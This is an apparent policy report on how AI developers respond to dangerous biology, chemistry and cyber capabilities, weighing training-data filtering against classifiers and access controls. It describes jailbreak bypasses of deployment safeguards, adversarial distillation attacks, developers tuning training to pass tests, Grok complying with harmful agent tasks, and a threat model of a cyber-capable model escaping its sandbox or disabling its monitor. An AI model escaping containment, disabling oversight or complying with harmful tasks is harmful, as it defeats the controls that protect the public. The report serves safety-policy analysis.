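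Google's description of Gemini 3 Pro's training data is too general to show whether the company removed weapons-related documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes the pretraining corpus as a large and diverse collection of public web documents, text, code, images, audio and video. It says post-training used examples of instructions, reinforcement learning data and human preferences.

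Google DeepMind has also said that it applies safety measures before a model reaches a critical level, "as part of our standard model development approach". If some of those measures change training, they are precautions by Google's account and would not need an alert to trigger them.

Meta's tests offer some indirect evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model refused more than 96 percent of requests about chemical weapons and roughly 60 percent of the BioTIER prompts, but only 2.2 percent of the virology questions that SecureBio thought a model should decline. It also scored 90.1 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Google had evidently made the model refuse openly dangerous requests, but there is little sign that Google trained it to avoid advanced virology or removed that subject from the training data. Meta chose the tests and was comparing Gemini with its own product, so a neutral evaluation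 would be more convincing.

### xAI's refusals and input filters

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. A critic wrote in *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* that the model would provide the formula for a nerve agent. In an update to the post, the critic reported xAI's reply that it relied on safeguards to prevent chemical and biological misuse and did not claim that Grok 4 was incapable of helping. A company that had removed the relevant knowledge would have had reason to mention it at that point, though this is only an inference.

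xAI then began to publish model cards:

- xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from August, reports tests of whether the model answered harmful requests, including tests with xAI's refusal policy written into the system prompt.
- xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, says that xAI pretrained the model on a "general purpose data corpus" and later trained it on demonstrations of correct refusals.
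- xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, describes similar demonstrations and adds that input filters reject some requests, including ones about biological and chemical weapons.
- xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, reports that the input filter refuses almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

The input filters are deployment safeguards. The demonstrations are a change in training, but xAI presented them as a way to carry out its general refusal policy, which also covers subjects unrelated to weapons. It did not cite a particular test result as the reason for the training. The cards came after the criticism of Grok 4, so outside pressure may have contributed.

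The training had better results in chats than in agent work. Grok 4.20 broke xAI's policy in at most 2 percent of ordinary harmful chats, even when users tried to jailbreak it, and xAI credited safety training with greatly improving this resistance. But when the model worked as an agent, it complied with 30 percent of harmful tasks.

Later models have had some outside testing. LatchBio reported in *Analyzing Grok 4.6 Safeguards* that Grok 4.6 was better than the other models tested at telling routine virus engineering work from disguised attempts at misuse. xAI says it uses refusal training to teach its models to judge the intent and risk of a task. LatchBio also found that Grok 4.6 performed about as well on tasks involving the most dangerous organisms as on those involving harmless ones. A filter aimed at dangerous pathogens might have produced a gap, although general skill in data analysis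 could hide it.

### The open-weight developers

It is unconfirmed whether the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi, or Mistral in France, tested their leading open-weight models for help with weapons or cyberattacks before releasing them, or filtered weapons material out of the training data. They may have done such work without publishing it.

In Meta's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused 66.1 percent of prompts about chemical weapons, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused 86.6 percent. Models rarely refuse this often by accident, so both developers probably trained theirs to refuse such requests, though a model can also learn to refuse from text written by other AI systems. Both models refused biology prompts much less often. DeepSeek-R1 refused 13.3 percent of the BioTIER prompts and Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2 percent, and neither refused any of the virology questions.

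In the tests that Meta published with Muse Glimmer, the newer Kimi K3 scored 48 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, close to Muse Spark's 49.7 percent, and it did better than Muse Spark on similar tests of molecular biology and human pathogens. Meta had judged Muse Spark to be high risk without safeguards, partly based on these tests. Meta did not publish Kimi K3's results on the tasks based on obstacles to an attack, so the comparison is incomplete. But if Kimi K3 is about as capable as Muse Spark, anyone can download a model that Meta would have released only with refusals and monitoring.

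Kimi K3 also scored 89.1 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so any filter that Moonshot used left most of that knowledge in place.

| Developer and model | Finding | Disclosed change in training | Evidence that the finding caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | High risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards | Data filtering and safety post-training | Weak for the filter, moderate for refusals |
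| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | High cyber risk not ruled out before safeguards | No change specific to hacking skill | Weak |
| Meta, Muse Glimmer | Moderate or lower risk | General safety training | None, since Meta found no high risk |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | Both reached the cyber alert threshold | None confirmed | None confirmed |
| xAI, Grok 4 and later | Possible dangerous biology capability | Demonstrations of refusals | Weak |
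| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Mistral | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Missing |

### The viruses left out of Evo 2

Evo 2, a biology model that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, is a clearer example of data exclusion. It learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. They planned to publish the model's weights and did not want people to use it to design or alter viruses that cause human disease.

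The developers publicly explained the exclusion, and the data they left out matched the danger. They excluded it as a precaution rather than in response to tests of Evo 2, since they had left out the same group of viruses when they trained the first Evo model in 2024. This was also easier than filtering web pages, because genome databases generally record what kind of virus a sequence comes from.

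The developers found that Evo 2 was poor at predicting the excluded viruses' sequences and the effects of mutations in their proteins. Other researchers later partly restored these abilities by training the published model further on viruses that infect humans, and the improvement extended to viruses that were not in the new training data. The recovered performance was modest, and predicting a sequence is far from making a working virus. But an attacker could get the missing data from public databases, as with the protein models in the October 2026 study.

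## Staying below a threshold or adding safeguards above it

A developer whose model is approaching a capability threshold can change the training to keep the model below it, or let the model cross it and add classifiers, access controls and security. Developers have mostly chosen to add safeguards, and their own policies help to explain why.

### What the policies require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four risk levels in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release and stronger security during development. One that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified them.

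The 2025 text includes data filtering and unlearning among its examples of possible safeguards, alongside refusal training, monitoring and vetted access, but OpenAI does not have to try them first. OpenAI wrote in the change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". Its Safety Advisory Group also tries to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive measures possible, and a new classifier would usually disrupt a launch much less than a new pretraining run.

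OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work under the framework. This is hard to reconcile with its o1 system card, where it gave a medium rating as its reason for strengthening safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the lower levels had helped people think about how capable different models were. They also gave OpenAI a reason to act before a model became dangerous, when it was easier to change the next model's training.

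Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment, dating from 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic loosened this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

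Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to protecting a model that reaches CB-1 with classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls for trusted users, jailbreak testing, and security. For CB-2, Anthropic plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. These plans do not mention filtering training data. The policy's recommendations for the industry are more flexible, asking a developer for a strong argument that its model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Filtering could form part of that argument, but Anthropic's own plan would still call for the classifiers.

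Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, in one of the better-documented attempts to limit a capability during training. This gained the company no exemption from the 2026 policy, because the policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations involving models that can automate much of AI research, though it says it may also pause in other cases. The policy also requires a public roadmap of safety goals, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents.

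Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) divides its protections into security and deployment mitigations. It counts safety fine-tuning as a deployment mitigation, even though fine-tuning changes the model. When a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google requires deployment mitigations before outside release, but not for internal use or further development. A worrying biology result therefore need not interrupt training if the model's security is adequate.

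In April 2026, Google also added a lower tier for less extreme risks, called Tracked Capability Levels. It covers CBRN weapons, automated AI research and misaligned models, but not cyberattacks. The new tier could lead Google to respond earlier to biological risks, whereas OpenAI removed its medium level.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on the catastrophic outcomes a model might contribute to in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control. Meta reported that it released Muse Spark 1.1 because it judged that mitigations had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". It is unconfirmed whether the framework requires or rewards any change to training data.

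Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025) based a template for company safety policies mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. The template has separate headings for safety mitigations, security mitigations and how well they work. It is unconfirmed whether the Code lists data filtering as a mitigation.

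| Policy | Main response to a model above a misuse threshold | Changes to training named as mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before release, and also during development at Critical | Refusal training, data filtering and unlearning, all optional |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Classifiers, trusted access and security for chemical and biological weapons | No data filtering |
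| Google, April 2026 | Deployment mitigations before outside release, plus security | Safety fine-tuning; data filtering unconfirmed |
| Meta | Mitigations that reduce the remaining risk to moderate or lower | Unconfirmed |

OpenAI and Anthropic do not require themselves to change a model's training before adding safeguards outside the model. Google's rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable do not require this either.

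### The reward for staying below

Developers still benefit under the policies when a model stays below a threshold, because they avoid the extra requirements. Google DeepMind considers the risk of further developing and releasing a model acceptable if the model is below all of the company's capability levels. Whether a change to training can keep a model below those levels depends on how the company tests the model.

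In 2025 OpenAI stopped using what it called the "flawed approach" of repeating capability tests on a model with its safeguards in place. It now tests a helpful-only version, so refusal training can no longer make a model count as less capable. Filtering the training data can still have this effect, because the helpful-only version is trained on the same filtered data.

This gives filtering an advantage that OpenAI did not advertise, but only for models close to the threshold. Suppose a company treats a score of 60 on a biology test as a sign of High capability. Its new model would score 63, but a filter reduces this to 57, so the company can release the model without the extra safeguards. The next model would score 78 without the filter and 72 with it, so the company needs the safeguards anyway, and its customers get a model that is worse at biology.

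These figures are invented, but real models pose the same problem. Opus 5 became much better at hacking without training on cyber tasks, and tools let a model look up what it never learned. A filter may therefore have to become broader with each generation to keep the model below the same threshold. The filter could still reduce the harm if someone defeats the other safeguards, but the policies don't clearly credit developers for making a model less dangerous if it stays above the threshold.

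A model also has to be far enough below a threshold for tests to detect the gap. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 and Opus 5 without proof that either had crossed a threshold, so a training-data filter that lowered one test score by a few points would probably not have changed either decision.

A data filter's benefits are also hard to see in a before-and-after comparison. Meta said it tested Muse Spark before and after applying safety mitigations, but it had filtered the training data before either test. Any knowledge the filter removed would be missing from both versions, so the comparison would measure only the effect of the later protections.

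#### The temptation to tune to the test

A developer that needs a score below 60 might remove papers that help with its own test from the training data, but leave in material that helps with other ways of making a weapon. It might also choose a checkpoint that happened to do badly. Neither would require dishonesty, since engineers naturally work on what they can measure. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic did either with a weapons test, but outsiders can't easily check when the threshold is private. OpenAI, for example, did not show METR the thresholds it used for gpt-oss.

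One remedy is to rely on more than a fixed score. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced predefined tests with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. OpenAI also considers all the available evidence. Using broader evidence makes it harder for a company to pass by improving one score, but it gives the company's own judgment more weight.

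*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the 2025 text isn't much of a commitment because it says too little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower tier but finds that Google still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Google can also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk remains acceptable. This may correct a threshold that was set too low, but it also lets Google raise the threshold instead of changing the model.

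Safeguards can also be tuned to a test. A classifier may learn to block familiar jailbreaks but miss new ones, so OpenAI kept some attacker models out of Astra's training. Outsiders can keep testing safeguards by attacking a released product, but they usually cannot measure the effect of filtering a commercial model's training data, because they would have to train a copy on the unfiltered data.

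OpenAI's December 2026 proposal for shared capability limits would not obviously favour filtering either. It would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and a weapons filter would probably barely change that for ordinary text. InfoCom reports that the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning.

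### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the clearest example of keeping a capability and controlling access to it. They are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic did not have to train a weaker model for the public and a stronger one for approved users.

Ordinary customers pay for this arrangement when the classifiers intervene in legitimate work. On Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, classifiers reportedly flagged 42 percent of Fable 5's calls and 5 percent of Opus 5's. Both figures are unconfirmed, but the implied reduction is plausible:

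(42 − 5) / 42 ≈ 88 percent

This is close to the 85 percent that Anthropic had predicted. Even if the figures are right, a developer may still get an answer to a flagged request by sending it to another model. A 42 percent flag rate on one test also does not mean that customers in general would see the same rate.

Opus 5 does not prove that limiting a capability in training reduces interruptions enough to be worthwhile, because Anthropic also changed what the classifiers allowed. Opus 5's weaker exploit writing may have made Anthropic more comfortable with that change, but leaving cyber tasks out of training may not have caused the weakness.

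Fable 5 also reportedly went out of service in June 2026, after people claimed to have bypassed its safeguards, and later returned. The cause of the suspension and any changes before the return are unconfirmed. If the account is correct, it shows that a company relying on deployment safeguards can withdraw a hosted model when they fail, but legitimate users then lose the whole model, not just its dangerous capabilities.

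### How deployment safeguards fail

A classifier can fail because an attacker defeats it or because it is not running. Anthropic's weapons classifiers were off for nearly a year on its human feedback platforms, leaving 133 million contractor chats without that protection. A better classifier would not have prevented this gap. The chats do not show that anyone sought or obtained help with a weapon.

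Someone who steals a model can run it without the classifiers. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it reasoned that a widely usable jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people an unguarded model. It added that few employees would be able to steal the model. That argument about probability is reasonable, but the loss would still be large if the unlikely theft occurred. Filtering the training data would still limit the dangerous knowledge in a stolen model, at least until the thief retrained it.

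An attacker may also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. In adversarial distillation, someone uses the model's answers without permission to train another model, which may lack the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the company strengthened its defences against attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which is particularly useful for such training. In an internal test, the average success rate of these attacks fell from 54 percent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

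Distillation may still work, because the test covered only hidden reasoning and attackers can still train on ordinary answers. A model that lacked an ability could not pass it on in this way. But OpenAI warned that a second model might learn skills useful for attacks from many harmless coding answers, so leaving hacking tasks out of the original model's training would not fully solve the problem in cybersecurity.

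Safeguards also have continuing costs, such as the extra computing power OpenAI uses for monitoring. OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and later acknowledged that its new safety requirements slowed releases. These examples concern agents with tools, so they are a poor guide to what a biology classifier in a chat product would cost. Filtering training data can be cheap by comparison, as *Deep Ignorance* showed, and a developer does it only once per corpus.

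### What a developer gives up by removing a capability

The main drawback of filtering training data is that the model cannot provide the missing knowledge to anyone, including legitimate users such as vaccine researchers. With a classifier, the developer can exempt a single laboratory while using the same model. OpenAI's trusted access programme shows how much such exemptions can matter for defensive work, since Astra completed most exploit-writing tasks with Daybreak Blue and almost none with standard access.

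Vetting may, however, favour large organisations that can easily prove who they are. A filter would treat everyone alike, but only because nobody would have the ability it removes. Removable modules might eventually give a developer both options, though Anthropic has not used them in a production model.

Mistakes are harder to correct in a pretraining filter than in a classifier, which a developer can update without retraining the model. Retraining gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million chip-hours, would cost about $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI could afford that, though a larger model would cost more. The delay and the repeated testing might matter more than the expense, because competitors could release their models in the meantime.

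Filtering pretraining data is therefore easier to justify as a precaution for the next model than as a repair for a finished one. OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before making a formal decision. The same forecast could lead OpenAI to prepare a filter before pretraining, but its framework does not require this.

Changing post-training costs less than repeating pretraining. Leaving out cyber tasks also lets the developer add them later for a special version, as long as it can keep that version secure. But leaving them out may achieve little if the model learns the same skills from ordinary programming.

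### Open and closed weights

A developer hosting a model can combine a modest filter with classifiers, and neither has to work perfectly. The same filter matters much more in an open release such as gpt-oss, where lasting protection depends mainly on training.

The testing standard should also be stricter. OpenAI says its capability tests should reflect the access that attackers will have, for example by including fine-tuning when it plans to release the weights. A filtered model that stays below High only until someone retrains it would fail such a test. If the filter is not strong enough, the developer has to withhold the weights or accept the risk.

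Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to accept a lower level of security if it decides that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. The company also takes into account whether similarly capable models are already public with few protections. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first establish that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk and announce the change, and it must remain more protective than the other developer.

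These clauses affect both strategies. If an attacker can download an equally capable model, neither a filter nor a classifier on the next model will do much to limit what the attacker can do. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, when a decision to proceed relies heavily on an argument about other companies' risks. This requirement makes the argument harder to use casually, but it doesn't make the filter or classifier more effective.

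### Biology and cyber

In biology, a developer can at least identify some of the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* showed with small models that removing it from the training data does little harm to general ability. Someone who wants to build a weapon also needs materials and laboratory skill, so missing instructions may be a real obstacle. The strongest objection, from Wei, is that a filter broad enough to matter in a frontier model would make the model much less useful to scientists.

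Hacking depends more on general programming skills that customers pay for than on a separate body of facts. Defenders also need these skills to find flaws before attackers do. Developers can therefore preserve more useful work by using a classifier to identify what the user is trying to do and giving vetted defenders access than by trying to remove the skills from the model.

But cyber skill can weaken the safeguards. A model that is good at hacking might break out of its sandbox or switch off its monitor, and knowing how to grow a virus would not help it do either. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy could compromise the company's ability to track and control all other risks. Cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

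OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical. On 18 August, it still described the update as future work, while some Astra training continued under new security rules. OpenAI set out the safeguards it required for Critical capabilities on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

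Astra kept its hacking skill, so the company depended on software barriers to contain a model unusually good at finding software flaws.
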